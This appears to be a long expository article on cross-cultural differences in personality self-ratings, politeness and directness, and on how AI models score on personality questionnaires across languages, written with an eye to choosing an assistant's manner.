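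Those answers could have come from stereotypes, so Heine and colleagues also analyzed ordinary self-ratings from about 1,700 students and recent graduates. Within Canada, people of Asian descent rated themselves as more interdependent and less independent than people of European descent did. The difference between Canada and Japan should have been even larger, but Canadians rated themselves higher than Japanese did on both interdependence and independence.

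This is good evidence that the comparison group matters, although nobody checked whom the participants were comparing themselves with. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) point out in *Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* that Asian Canadians may have compared themselves with a stereotype of European Canadians.

### Are people in poor countries more conscientious?

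Conscientiousness became the main test case because national self-ratings seemed to be the reverse of what people's behavior suggested. Levine and Norenzayan had measured the pace of life in large cities in 31 countries by timing pedestrians and postal clerks and checking whether public clocks were right. Japan and Western Europe were fastest, and economically undeveloped countries were slowest. But Japanese students rate themselves unusually low in conscientiousness, while students in Benin, Senegal and Burkina Faso rate themselves very high.

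Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, compared national scores with indicators such as the speed of postal clerks, the accuracy of bank clocks, wealth and life expectancy. Self-rated conscientiousness correlated negatively with these indicators, but perceptions of national character (ratings of what a typical member of a nation is like) matched them well. The researchers concluded that problems such as the reference-group effect make national averages of self-ratings untrustworthy.

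However, the reference-group effect alone cannot easily explain a negative correlation. In the two towns, people compared themselves with their local average, which made the scores equal. For the less punctual town to score higher, people in A would have to judge themselves by a standard above their real average. They might do so in a town that is strict about time, but this is an extra assumption.

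The indicators are also open to doubt. In *An attempt to validate national mean scores of Conscientiousness* (2010), Mõttus, Allik and Realo objected that only a few people look after a country's bank clocks, so the clocks may be weak evidence about everyone else. They compared conscientiousness scores with 18 national indicators and found that the facets of conscientiousness related to the indicators in very different ways, some of which they had predicted.

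Correlations across countries also need not match correlations across individuals. In their paper on 21 countries, Mõttus and colleagues cite a classic American example. Immigrants were somewhat more likely than other people to be illiterate, but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, apparently because immigrants settled where the existing population was better educated. Similarly, conscientious people may tend to live longer than their neighbors even if people in the most conscientious countries don't live the longest.

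Levine and Norenzayan's own data show that the choice of indicator can change the conclusion. Faster places tended to have higher smoking rates, although conscientious individuals smoke less. A researcher who had used smoking instead of clock accuracy might have concluded that the slow countries were the conscientious ones. The match with national character is also weak evidence, because people may infer that a nation is conscientious from its wealth and punctual trains.

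### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can test for different standards more directly by asking everyone to rate the same people. They use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented characters. One describes Alex, who rarely works less than 12 hours a day and last took a holiday five years ago. If students in one country have more lenient standards than students in another, they should rate Alex higher on striving to achieve.

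The vignettes can also correct people's self-ratings. Suppose a student rates herself 4 and rates three characters 2, 3 and 5. A stricter student rates himself 3 and the same characters 1, 2 and 4. Both place themselves between the second and third characters, so they get the same corrected score.

Mõttus and colleagues gave 30 vignettes, five for each facet of conscientiousness, to 2,965 students in 21 countries. The students had already rated themselves on the same scales. The results gave little support to the reference-group effect:

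- Students' country explained about 4% of the variation in a typical vignette's ratings, compared with about 9% for self-ratings.
- Countries that rated the characters higher did not consistently rate themselves higher.
- Correcting the self-ratings moved a country only about two places in the rankings on average.
- Corrected conscientiousness still correlated negatively with wealth and life expectancy.

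These findings make it unlikely that different standards explain most of the puzzle, at least among students. But the vignettes had to make sense in every country, so many were abstract, which can hide differences in standards. If a vignette describes someone only as usually on time, readers in towns A and B will imagine different behavior and may both answer 4. Their different standards would show if the vignette specified that the person is on time 80% of the time.

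The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* also challenges the effect, using three large international datasets on social status. People in richer countries rated their own status higher on average. If they had compared themselves only with their neighbors, average ratings should have been unrelated to national wealth. This shows that people don't always use purely local standards, but it may not apply to personality, because most people have some idea of whether their country is rich, while far fewer know how punctual or agreeable foreigners are.

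### Extreme answers and flattering ones

Some people prefer the ends of a rating scale whatever they are rating. Most of the students in the vignette study placed themselves on the conscientious side of the midpoint, so those who liked extreme answers tended to choose 5 where others chose 4. A country with many such people would have a higher average even if its people were no more conscientious.

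In a second analysis of the same data, *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* (2012), Mõttus, Allik and colleagues measured extreme answering by counting how often students gave the invented characters a 1 or a 5. Across the 22 samples, extreme answering correlated at 0.70 with average self-rated conscientiousness. After the researchers adjusted for extreme and neutral answers, the correlation between conscientiousness and national wealth weakened from −0.71 to −0.33, and its correlation with life expectancy weakened from −0.65 to −0.26. Neither adjusted correlation was statistically significant.

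Extreme answering therefore seems to explain more of the link between conscientiousness and national wealth than different standards do. But the adjustment may exaggerate its role. Extreme answers were more common in poorer countries, so adjusting for them would weaken the link even if some of the difference in conscientiousness were real. Extreme answering also varies within countries. Hong Kong had the lowest rate of all the samples, and the mainland Chinese city of Changchun had the highest.

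The adjustment hardly changed individuals' scores, which correlated at 0.98 with the originals, but the corrected and original rankings of the samples correlated at only 0.68. A bias too small to matter when comparing two people can still change how countries rank, because country averages differ much less than individuals do.

People may also differ in their general tendency to rate themselves favorably. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) describes an analysis of Japanese and American self-ratings that corrected for this tendency, which strongly affected the American answers. After the correction, the Japanese scored higher than the Americans on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, and lower on neuroticism and agreeableness.

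### What invariance studies find

Comparing countries' average scores requires scalar invariance; metric invariance, the level below, is not enough. In *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) reviewed 233 publications and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. They warn against drawing conclusions from differences in national averages. The table shows some of the better results, including those for a questionnaire based on the six-trait HEXACO model.

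| Questionnaire | Groups compared | Highest level of invariance reached |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory, 44 items | 31 countries | Metric, except for neuroticism |
| NEO PI-R | 23 cultures | Scalar, except for openness |
| IPIP-NEO-120, a free questionnaire modeled on the NEO PI-R | 12 countries, all in English | Scalar for neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness; metric for agreeableness and openness |
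| Big Five Inventory-2, a 15-item version | France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the US | Scalar |
| HEXACO-PI-R | 16 languages | Metric |

A computer search chose the items of the 15-item version to work well in five Western countries, so the scalar results may not hold elsewhere. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a broader test of another short questionnaire, which reached metric but not full scalar invariance in nearly representative samples from 19 countries on all continents.

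A questionnaire can pass invariance tests and still give misleading country averages. As Mõttus and colleagues explain, these tests detect items that behave differently from the other items on the same scale. If strict standards lower every conscientiousness answer in a country by half a point, no item stands out, and the country looks less conscientious. Scalar invariance for conscientiousness in 23 cultures therefore doesn't settle the dispute about that trait. These scales are safer to use within a single country, as the World Bank's *In Depth Review of Conscientiousness and Educational Issues* advises.

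### Who is a "highly agreeable" assistant being compared with?

Trait words such as "agreeable" and "punctual" have no unit of measurement. If "very punctual" means one standard deviation above the local average, it could mean being on time 98% of the time in town A and 80% in town B. "Highly agreeable" is also relative to a population, so an instruction to be highly agreeable doesn't specify a behavior unless it includes the population.

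A developer who writes "highly agreeable" is probably thinking of people they know, such as colleagues and customers. At a large American AI company, many of these people will be educated English speakers. A developer who borrows a target score from a personality test is using a more definite population, but often a similar one, because the test's reference sample is often American.

A language model has no neighbors to compare itself with. It learned how people use "agreeable" from text by millions of writers, who each applied it by local standards, and from further training on examples and ratings. If most of the relevant text was in English, the model probably associates the word with someone English-speaking writers would find very agreeable. This is an inference, and the association could vary by model or prompt language.

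Users add another comparison population, since they judge an assistant against the people around them. Suppose people in the developer's office challenge a weak plan eight times out of ten, while a user's colleagues do so twice out of ten. An assistant that challenges weak plans five times out of ten will seem agreeable to the developer and argumentative to the user. Both descriptions are accurate by their own standards, so asking users in each country to rate the assistant's agreeableness from 1 to 5 would not show the developer what to change.

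A description of behavior avoids much of this. "If an error in the user's calculation changes the result, point it out in the first sentence" requires no comparison with other people. Testers in Lagos and Osaka can read the same transcript and agree on whether the assistant did it, even if only one of them finds it blunt. Heine and colleagues recommend objective response scales for the same reason. They also cite research in which ratings of values didn't show the differences that specialists expected between Chinese and American people, but questions about concrete scenarios did.

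Every part of the description has to be concrete. "Point out errors politely" still depends on local standards of politeness, and "keep criticism brief" depends on local standards of brevity unless the developer gives a length. A concrete behavior can also mean different things in different places, which is why Mõttus and colleagues struggled to write specific vignettes for 21 countries. Pointing out an error in the first sentence may seem helpful to one user and humiliating to another, and a developer can only learn this by asking users.

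## Do cultures agree on when to be direct, deferential or warm?

Personality scores describe how people differ, but a developer choosing an assistant's manner needs to know which behavior people approve of. In many places, people speak more carefully to superiors and strangers than to friends, but they disagree about how much care a remark needs and whether a hint shows more respect than a plain statement. The speakers' relationship and the setting often matter as much as nationality.

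### The weight of a difficult remark

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published the most influential theory of politeness in 1978 and revised it in 1987. The theory is based on face, a person's public self-image, which they divided into two wants. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A request threatens negative face because granting it takes time or effort. A correction mostly threatens positive face because it implies that the other person made a mistake.

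Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers judge how serious the threat is by adding up three things:

$$W = D + P + R$$

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is the size of the imposition. As the weight *W* rises, speakers move from plain statements to friendly ones, then to hedges and apologies, then to hints, and finally to saying nothing.

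Suppose a junior analyst notices that a senior colleague's report gives sales as 2.3 million when the correct figure is 3.2 million. Score each factor from 1 to 5. If the analyst barely knows the colleague, the distance might be 4, the power 4 and the imposition 3, for a total of 11. For a close friend of the same rank, the total might be 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The analyst could tell the friend directly:

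> The sales figure on page 4 is wrong. It should be 3.2 million.

The senior colleague might get an indirect version:

> Sorry to bother you with this, and I may have misread the table, but could the sales figure on page 4 be 3.2 million?

In the indirect version, the analyst apologizes for interrupting, says they may have misread, and leaves the colleague to announce the correction. A hint would be even less direct: "I had trouble matching page 4 with the table in the appendix." The colleague might then spot the error or just explain how to read the table.

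The theory allows for cultural differences in the three values. Grainger notes in *We're Not In A Club Now* that Brown and Levinson expected the ranking of impositions to vary with culture and situation. In an office where juniors check their seniors' figures as part of the job, the correction might count as 1 instead of 3. People in two offices could therefore follow the same rule and choose different words.

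Adding the factors together doesn't fit all the evidence, though. Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang found in 1992 that the other person's status affected Koreans' wording more than Americans'. Weighting the factors differently in each culture would account for that, but not for their finding that when one factor is very large, the others matter less. For example, people word a request for an enormous favor carefully even to a close friend. The factors also affect each other, since asking someone to fetch you a coffee is a bigger imposition if that person is your boss.

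A more basic objection is that softening a request doesn't make it more polite in every culture. The anthropologist Judith Irvine, who worked in a Wolof-speaking community in Senegal, reported that people there considered a direct request more polite than a hedged one.

### How directly people make requests

The best-known comparison of requests is the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper published as a book in 1989. Participants, mostly students, read short scenes with a line missing and wrote what they would say. In one scene a student wants a roommate to clean the kitchen, and in another a police officer wants a driver to move a car.

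The researchers sorted the requests into three broad levels of directness. "Clean up the kitchen" is direct. "Could you clean up the kitchen?" is conventionally indirect, because it is literally a question but everyone recognizes it as a request. "The kitchen is a mess" is a hint. The table gives approximate shares for five languages.

| Language | Direct | Conventionally indirect |
|---|---|---|
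| Argentinian Spanish | 39% | 59% |
| Hebrew | 33% | 59% |
| Canadian French | 24% | 69% |
| German | 21% | 77% |
| Australian English | 10% | 82% |

Argentinians made direct requests about four times as often as Australians, so there is no single Western level of directness. Rose (1992), in *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*, points out that the project behind this comparison concentrated on Western languages and relied on questionnaires, which record what people think they would say. Its results therefore cannot show where East Asian languages would fall.

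Film dialogue shows a similar pattern for two of these languages. *Directive Speech Acts in English and Spanish Filmspeak* (De Pablos-Ortega, 2020) compared requests, orders and similar lines in 12 English and 12 Spanish films and found more indirectness in the English ones. The dialogue is invented, though scriptwriters presumably want it to sound natural to their audience.

Indirectness isn't a measure of politeness. CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, a teaching resource on the project's early results, warns that Australians are not necessarily more polite than the other groups. "Could you" is so routine in English that it may take the speaker little effort. Polish speakers rarely use questions this way, and might take the Polish equivalent of "Can you pass the salt?" as a real question about whether they can.

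In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, Blum-Kulka found that Israelis and Americans both rated hints as less polite than plainer, conventionally indirect requests. She argued that a hint imposes on listeners by making them work out what the speaker wants. Israelis also value *dugri*, or straight talk, as a sign of sincerity. Brown and Levinson, who had ranked hints as more polite, replied that the effort of interpreting a hint matters only where people highly value a superior's time. They thereby conceded that the ranking of strategies can differ between cultures, which goes further than allowing the size of an imposition to differ.

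### High-context and low-context styles

The usual way to describe such differences is the anthropologist Edward Hall's 1976 distinction between low-context and high-context communication. In a low-context style, speakers put most of their meaning into words, while in a high-context style they leave much of it to the setting, the relationship and what both people already know. Writers often call the United States and Germany low-context, and Japan, China and Korea high-context.

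Hall based the distinction largely on observation and did not measure countries on it. Peter Cardon reviewed the research in 2008 and found that many writers cited Hall's country rankings although little systematic evidence supported them. The label also combines habits that can occur separately. For example, someone can criticize openly but expect others to notice when they are tired, or hint at criticism but give very explicit instructions. In *The Influence of Cultural Individualism-Collectivism, Self Construals, and Individual Values* (1996), Gudykunst, Matsumoto and colleagues note that communication styles vary within cultures as well as between them.

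Studies comparing how indirectly East Asians and Americans communicate have had mixed results. On a questionnaire Holtgraves published in 1997, Koreans scored higher than Americans both on speaking indirectly and on looking for hidden meanings in what others say. But Berrios, Hu and Vaid (2025), in *Choosing One's Words*, found no overall difference on the conversational indirectness scale between 56 native speakers of English and 32 of Korean. The Koreans were studying in the United States and may have adapted to it or been unusually direct to begin with. A moderate difference could also easily go undetected in groups this small.

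The goal of a conversation matters too. *The Perceived Value of Direct and Indirect Influence Strategies* reports how 138 American, 41 Japanese and 44 Korean students would try to influence someone. All three groups named direct strategies as their first choice and indirect ones as a last resort, and the students' power predicted which strategies they reported. But asking people how they get their way is different from asking how they would criticize a superior. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), for example, found that Japanese employees used more apologies and other polite wording than Americans in emails to a boss.

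### The same people at work and elsewhere

Some of the disagreement may come from asking how indirect people are in general. Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of setting in *Conversing Across Cultures* (2003). In one experiment, 82 European American and 137 East Asian students at an American university each thought of someone they met only at work or only outside it, then answered Holtgraves's questionnaire about that person. Scores range from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean more indirectness.

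| Group | At work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|
| European American students | 2.94 | 3.72 |
| East Asian students | 3.74 | 3.61 |

The groups differed only at work, where the Americans became more direct. The same pattern appeared in a separate experiment with business students in the United States, China and South Korea. The Koreans in that experiment were also more indirect at work than elsewhere, perhaps because rank matters more in an office.

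Sanchez-Burks and colleagues attribute the American pattern to an old Calvinist belief that people should keep personal feelings out of work. They cite earlier research in which Americans raised in Presbyterian or Methodist homes showed the pattern more strongly than those raised as Catholics. Whatever its origin, the pattern means that "Americans are direct" may be a reasonable guide to project meetings but a poor one to conversations between friends.

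Even at work, individuals overlap a great deal. The test results imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 within each group, so the gap of 0.80 is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the European American student would be more indirect than the East Asian student in about one out of three random pairs.

How direct people are may also depend on the language they are using. In another experiment, 151 bilingual Thai employees of two American companies answered the questionnaire in either Thai or English. Those who answered in English reported being less indirect at work than outside it, while those who answered in Thai reported no difference. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues assigned the languages at random, but 83% of the people given the Thai form returned it, compared with 54% of those given the English form. The two groups may therefore have differed in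 other ways, such as how comfortable they were with English.

Being used to indirectness also doesn't guarantee understanding a particular hint. The researchers gave 161 business students a note that an American had written about someone's poor evaluation. The note praised three strengths, briefly mentioned that some other areas were poor, and ended with "Good job!" The real scores averaged 3.14 out of 9, but the students' guesses averaged about 6. Students in China and South Korea did no better than the Americans. The translated note may have lost some cues, but the American students read the original and were also far off.

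Judgments of politeness also vary with age and sex. Florida Tech describes a study in which 280 adults watched short videos and rated how polite the speakers were. Older adults found teasing less polite than younger adults did, and men were more likely than women to consider blunt remarks polite. British participants rated kind lies as more polite than Americans did, although both groups speak English.

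### Power distance

Deference raises a separate question about how people regard rank. The psychologist Geert Hofstede defined power distance as how far a society's less powerful members expect and accept that power is unequal. He measured it with IBM's employee surveys from 1967 to 1973, which produced over 110,000 completed questionnaires. His index combines three questions: how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, how their own boss makes decisions, and how they would like a boss to make them.

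Malaysia scored 104, India 77, France 68, South Korea 60, Japan 54, the United States 40, Germany 35 and Israel 13. As with requests, countries don't divide neatly into East and West, since France scored higher than Japan and South Korea.

Brendan McSweeney argued in 2002 that employees of one company cannot represent whole nations, especially since some countries had fewer than 200 respondents. Using only IBM employees makes the jobs more comparable, but a Malaysian who worked for an American computer company in 1970 may tell us little about Malaysians today.

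The index is also a poor guide to individuals. Hofstede chose questions whose national averages rose and fell together, but individuals' answers need not follow the same pattern. When Paul Spector and colleagues gave a later version of the questionnaire to people in 23 countries and provinces, most of its scales had poor internal consistency at the individual level. In 2016, Vas Taras and colleagues combined hundreds of studies of work-related values and estimated that about 80% of the variation was within countries.

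A high score can also describe an arrangement people dislike. For GLOBE, an international study published in 2004, Robert House and colleagues asked managers how much power distance there was in their society and how much there should be. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average across societies was about 5.2 for the first question and about 2.7 for the second. Employees who are afraid to contradict their boss may wish they could, so a developer cannot infer from a country's high power distance that its users would like a deferential assistant.

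### Languages that force a choice

An English speaker can say "Today is Saturday" to a child, a friend or a company president without marking anyone's rank. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto pointed out in 1988 that Japanese speakers cannot, because the verb form depends on the relationship. Korean has a similar system. The table shows three levels in each language, though both have others.

| Level | Japanese | Korean |
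|---|---|---|
| Plain, as to a close friend | *Kyō wa doyōbi da* | *Oneureun toyoiriya* |
| Polite | *Kyō wa doyōbi desu* | *Oneureun toyoirieyo* |
| More formal | *Kyō wa doyōbi de gozaimasu* | *Oneureun toyoirimnida* |

The sentence is neither a request nor a criticism, so Brown and Levinson's formula gives no reason to soften it. But the speaker still has to choose a level of formality, and none is neutral, because the plain form can sound too familiar and the formal one distant. Japanese newspapers and essays use plain forms without seeming rude, but they don't address a particular person.

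French and German speakers must choose between a familiar and a formal word for "you". French uses *tu* for friends, family and children and *vous* for strangers and superiors. German makes a similar distinction between *du* and *Sie*. A speaker can avoid the word for a sentence or two, but rarely for a whole conversation. The rules also change with the setting. Colleagues in one German office may all use *du*, while those next door use *Sie*.

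In 1989, Sachiko Ide used Japanese honorifics to argue against Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness. In their theory, a speaker chooses a strategy to achieve a goal, such as borrowing money without giving offense. Ide called this volition. She argued that Japanese speakers also rely on *wakimae*, or discernment: recognizing one's place in a situation and using the form that convention requires. A student may use an honorific verb for a professor's actions even when the student wants nothing from the professor or the professor is absent.

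Ide had evidence from a 1986 study she published with Beverly Hill and others, in which Japanese and American students said which expressions they would use to borrow a pen from different people. The Japanese students largely agreed on which expressions suited which people, while the Americans' choices varied more. The Americans also adjusted their wording to the person, so discernment isn't unique to Japan, but Japanese conventions left less room for personal choice.

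Some critics of Ide reply that following a convention can still be strategic, because it helps the speaker keep good relations with the group. Japanese speakers also change levels within a conversation, for instance to show closeness. These are fair points against a strict division between convention and choice, but Ide's main objection still holds. A theory of when to add politeness cannot fully explain forms that speakers have to use in every sentence. For the same reason, an assistant could follow an instruction to be "neither formal nor familiar" fairly well in English but not in Korean.

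### Is warmth excited or calm?

Directness can express warmth. Among friends in Uruguay, "Give me a cigarette" is an ordinary request that assumes closeness. A British friend is more likely to ask "Have you got any cigarettes on you?" and explain why they need one. Many Greeks regard helping friends and relatives as a duty, so softening a request heavily can suggest that the speaker doubts the relationship. Brown and Levinson's theory can account for this directness as positive politeness, which expresses friendliness instead of caution.

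People also differ in which pleasant feelings they value. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes the emotions people feel from their ideal affect, the emotions they would like to feel. In 2006, Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung asked European American, Asian American and Hong Kong Chinese students how often they felt various emotions and how often they would like to. Both American groups valued excitement and enthusiasm more than the Hong Kong students did. The Asian Americans and the Hong Kong students valued calm and peacefulness more than the European Americans did.

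Culture was a better predictor of the emotions the students wanted to feel than of the emotions they actually felt, which temperament did more to explain. A questionnaire about people's usual moods would therefore be a poor guide to the tone they admire.

Children may learn these ideals early. In 2007, Tsai and colleagues found that characters in bestselling American storybooks had more excited expressions and wider smiles than those in Taiwanese ones. They also read preschool children either an exciting or a calm story, and those who heard the exciting one were more likely to prefer exciting activities afterwards, whichever country they came from. One story can only have a brief effect, but the result suggests that children pick up such preferences from what they see and hear.

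Ideal affect can also influence whom people choose to help them. In a 2014 study by Tamara Sims, Tsai and colleagues, the more people valued excitement, the more likely they were to choose a doctor who promoted an energetic, exciting life over a doctor who promoted a calm life. A doctor can be equally kind in either style, so "warm" alone doesn't specify which style a patient or an assistant's user would like.

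### Which qualities do people admire in a leader?

GLOBE tested approval most directly. About 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies rated 112 qualities on a scale from 1 (greatly hinders outstanding leadership) to 7 (greatly contributes to it). The researchers counted a quality as universally admired if it averaged above 6 overall and above 5 in at least 95% of the societies.

Twenty-two qualities passed, including being honest, just, trustworthy, encouraging, dependable and communicative. Eight were undesirable nearly everywhere, including being irritable, ruthless, dictatorial and "nonexplicit". Whether another 35 were desirable depended on the society. The table shows the lowest and highest national averages for some of these that concern directness, deference and warmth.

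| Quality | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Formal | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Status-conscious | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Compassionate | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Sensitive | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Enthusiastic | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Subdued | 1.3 | 6.2 |

A score of 4 means that a quality makes no difference, so even the society most favorable to indirect leaders considered indirectness only slightly helpful. Societies disagreed more about deference, since a concern for status seriously harms a leader in some places and clearly helps in others. Among warm qualities, being encouraging was universally admired, but compassion and enthusiasm were not.

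The lists are less exact than they look. GLOBE explained "nonexplicit" and "indirect" to the managers in very similar terms, both involving metaphors and examples, yet it classed "nonexplicit" as universally undesirable and "indirect" as dependent on culture. People may also agree on a word but disagree about what conduct it describes. Managers everywhere want a communicative leader, but an Israeli manager might picture someone frank, while a Japanese manager might picture someone who quietly keeps everyone informed.

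Societies also differ in how readily people choose the ends of a scale, which could widen some of these ranges. But this probably doesn't explain why some societies' averages for "formal" and "status-conscious" fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. A greater limitation is that the managers were judging leaders, and people may want different qualities in someone who works for them. For example, they might admire decisiveness in a boss but find it presumptuous in an assistant.

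## Does an assistant have the same traits in every language?

Assistants often answer personality questionnaires differently in different languages, and their writing also changes somewhat. The shifts follow no common pattern. In one study, switching from English to Chinese lowered one model's openness score and raised another's. Questionnaire results are hard to interpret because scales built for people measure language models poorly. Studies of what assistants write in conversation provide better evidence, but there are fewer of them.

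### Do human scales measure anything in a language model?

To give a model a personality test, researchers prompt it with each item, such as "I am the life of the party", and ask for a rating from 1 to 5. They usually run the whole test many times because a model's answers vary a little from run to run.

The best evidence for the scores comes from a 2025 study of 18 models by Serapio-García and colleagues, who used a 300-item questionnaire and the shorter Big Five Inventory. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the models answered more than half a million items. In the largest instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, the scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established measures of the same traits. *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*,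 from St John's College, Cambridge, reports that the scores were less reliable in small models and in base models, which have only learned to continue text.

The team used prompts to set a trait to any of nine levels, and the social media posts that a model then wrote changed to match. So the questionnaire scores carry some information about a model's other writing, at least when a prompt has specified the trait.

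Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, examined whether personality scores describe the models themselves. They first checked whether the items in five Big Five inventories made sense for a language model. The original human items, which ask about things like leaving one's belongings around, did not reach an acceptable standard, but items adapted for language models could. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 model families.

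Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. The five-factor structure was also missing, since four of the five traits correlated with each other at 0.92 or more and were practically one trait.

The team compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and instruction tuning seemed to have moved scores towards socially desirable traits. This could explain why four traits merged, since models with more of this training would score higher on every admired trait at once.

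*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* shows that the scores can be similar. The table gives Big Five Inventory averages for three generations of OpenAI models, each tested 20 times, next to human averages.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
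| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

Agreeableness scores barely changed across three generations of models that differ greatly in ability. Conscientiousness and extraversion scores did change, but every model's scores resemble those of an open, kind and calm person.

The two teams' results are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation. Serapio-García and colleagues gave each model many short descriptions of people to portray, while Zierahn and colleagues compared one model with another. A questionnaire can distinguish a language model's consistent portrayals of an extravert and an introvert without being able to distinguish one assistant's default manner from another's.

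Acquiescence is a further problem. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted", to an extent highly unusual in people. Their answers also did not reproduce the five factors. These models are old, but the 2026 results on factor structure suggest that the problem persists in newer ones.

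Questionnaire scores may also be a poor guide to how models behave with users. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* compared two profiles for each of eight open models and found that they differed substantially. One profile came from questionnaires, and the other from how likely the model was to answer real users' questions in ways that expressed particular values or traits. Better questionnaire items may not be enough to fix this, because *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found a gap between self-description and behavior even with a test designed for language models.

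If a model scores lower on openness when tested in Chinese, its answers to the openness items have changed. Only evidence from conversations could show that the assistant is also less curious with Chinese users.

### Three causes of a shift

Bilingual people also answer personality questions differently depending on the language. *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Spanish-English bilinguals scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English than in Spanish, and lower on neuroticism. People in the United States differed in similar ways from people in Mexico when each group answered in its own language. The cause of the shift may be different in language models.

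Suppose a model gets a higher extraversion score in Slovak than in English. The table shows three possible causes.

| Cause | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The translated scale | An item means something slightly different in Slovak | Give the model two different Slovak translations |
| A learned stereotype | Slovak text prompts the answers that the training data associate with Slovaks | Vary the language and the stated nationality separately |
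| A real change in conduct | The assistant also writes more sociable replies to Slovak users | Compare its replies to ordinary requests in both languages |

A stereotype can also cause a real change in behavior, so the last two may occur together. But behavior can change without a stereotype. For example, an assistant writing in Korean has to choose a level of politeness, regardless of any stereotypes about Koreans in its training data.

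### Questionnaires in English and Chinese

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China published a comparison of five chatbots in *Royal Society Open Science*. According to RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat answered 60 items in English and Chinese, 30 times per language. Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, also answered in French. The researchers prompted the chatbots to answer as themselves. All five models date from early 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

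GPT-4o scored lower on openness in Chinese than in English, but DeepSeek-V3 scored higher. Translation alone probably doesn't explain these opposite shifts, because all the models were presumably given the same Chinese items, and a mistranslation that made the openness items sound less attractive should have lowered most models' scores. Models may instead give their most socially desirable answers in the language that dominated their training. GPT-4o and Le Chat were more agreeable, conscientious and open in English, while the Chinese models scored higher on trust and intellectual curiosity in Chinese. But Google's Gemini doesn't fit this explanation, because it was more conscientious and less neurotic in Chinese.

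The researchers also compared the chatbots with human averages from the United States, China and France. No model matched the average for the country where it was developed, and the Chinese models were very unlike the Chinese population. Developers evidently don't pass on their country's average personality to their models, although a model might still reproduce stereotypes about a country's people.

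Results for newer models are just as mixed. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that switching from English to Chinese could raise one of a model's scores and lower another. The overall shift was smallest for GPT-5.4 and larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. A few items, which differed by model, produced much of the change. Anyone who finds a shift should therefore check individual items before calling it a change in a broad trait.

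*AIPsychoBench*, a benchmark built from psychological scales, covers more languages. In 43 of its 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. The largest difference, equivalent to about 1.4 points on a seven-point item, was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. Such a large shift on a religious subject looks more like an effect of associating Arabic with religion than an effect of wording, but the comparison can't rule out a translation effect.

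### Two translations of the same questionnaire

To test the effect of translation, Amidei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a 24-item yes-or-no questionnaire based on the psychologist Hans Eysenck's model of personality. Extraversion and neuroticism have six items each, so their scores run from 0 to 6. For each of five languages besides English, the researchers used a published translation that psychologists had checked on people and another from Google Translate. GPT-4o answered each version 100 times.

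| Language | Extraversion, published | Extraversion, machine | Neuroticism, published | Neuroticism, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 3.05 | n/a | 3.11 | n/a |
| Hebrew | 3.12 | 3.35 | 2.70 | 1.29 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 4.18 | 4.17 | 2.56 | 2.48 |
| Slovak | 4.45 | 4.15 | 2.47 | 2.66 |
| Spanish | 3.61 | 4.60 | 2.79 | 1.15 |
| Turkish | 3.81 | 3.74 | 1.19 | 1.75 |

GPT-4o scored over a point higher on extraversion in Portuguese and Slovak than in English, and this held for both translations of the test in each language. One translator's odd wording is therefore an unlikely cause. But both translations come from the same English items, so they could share a flaw where the language has no close equivalent to the English.

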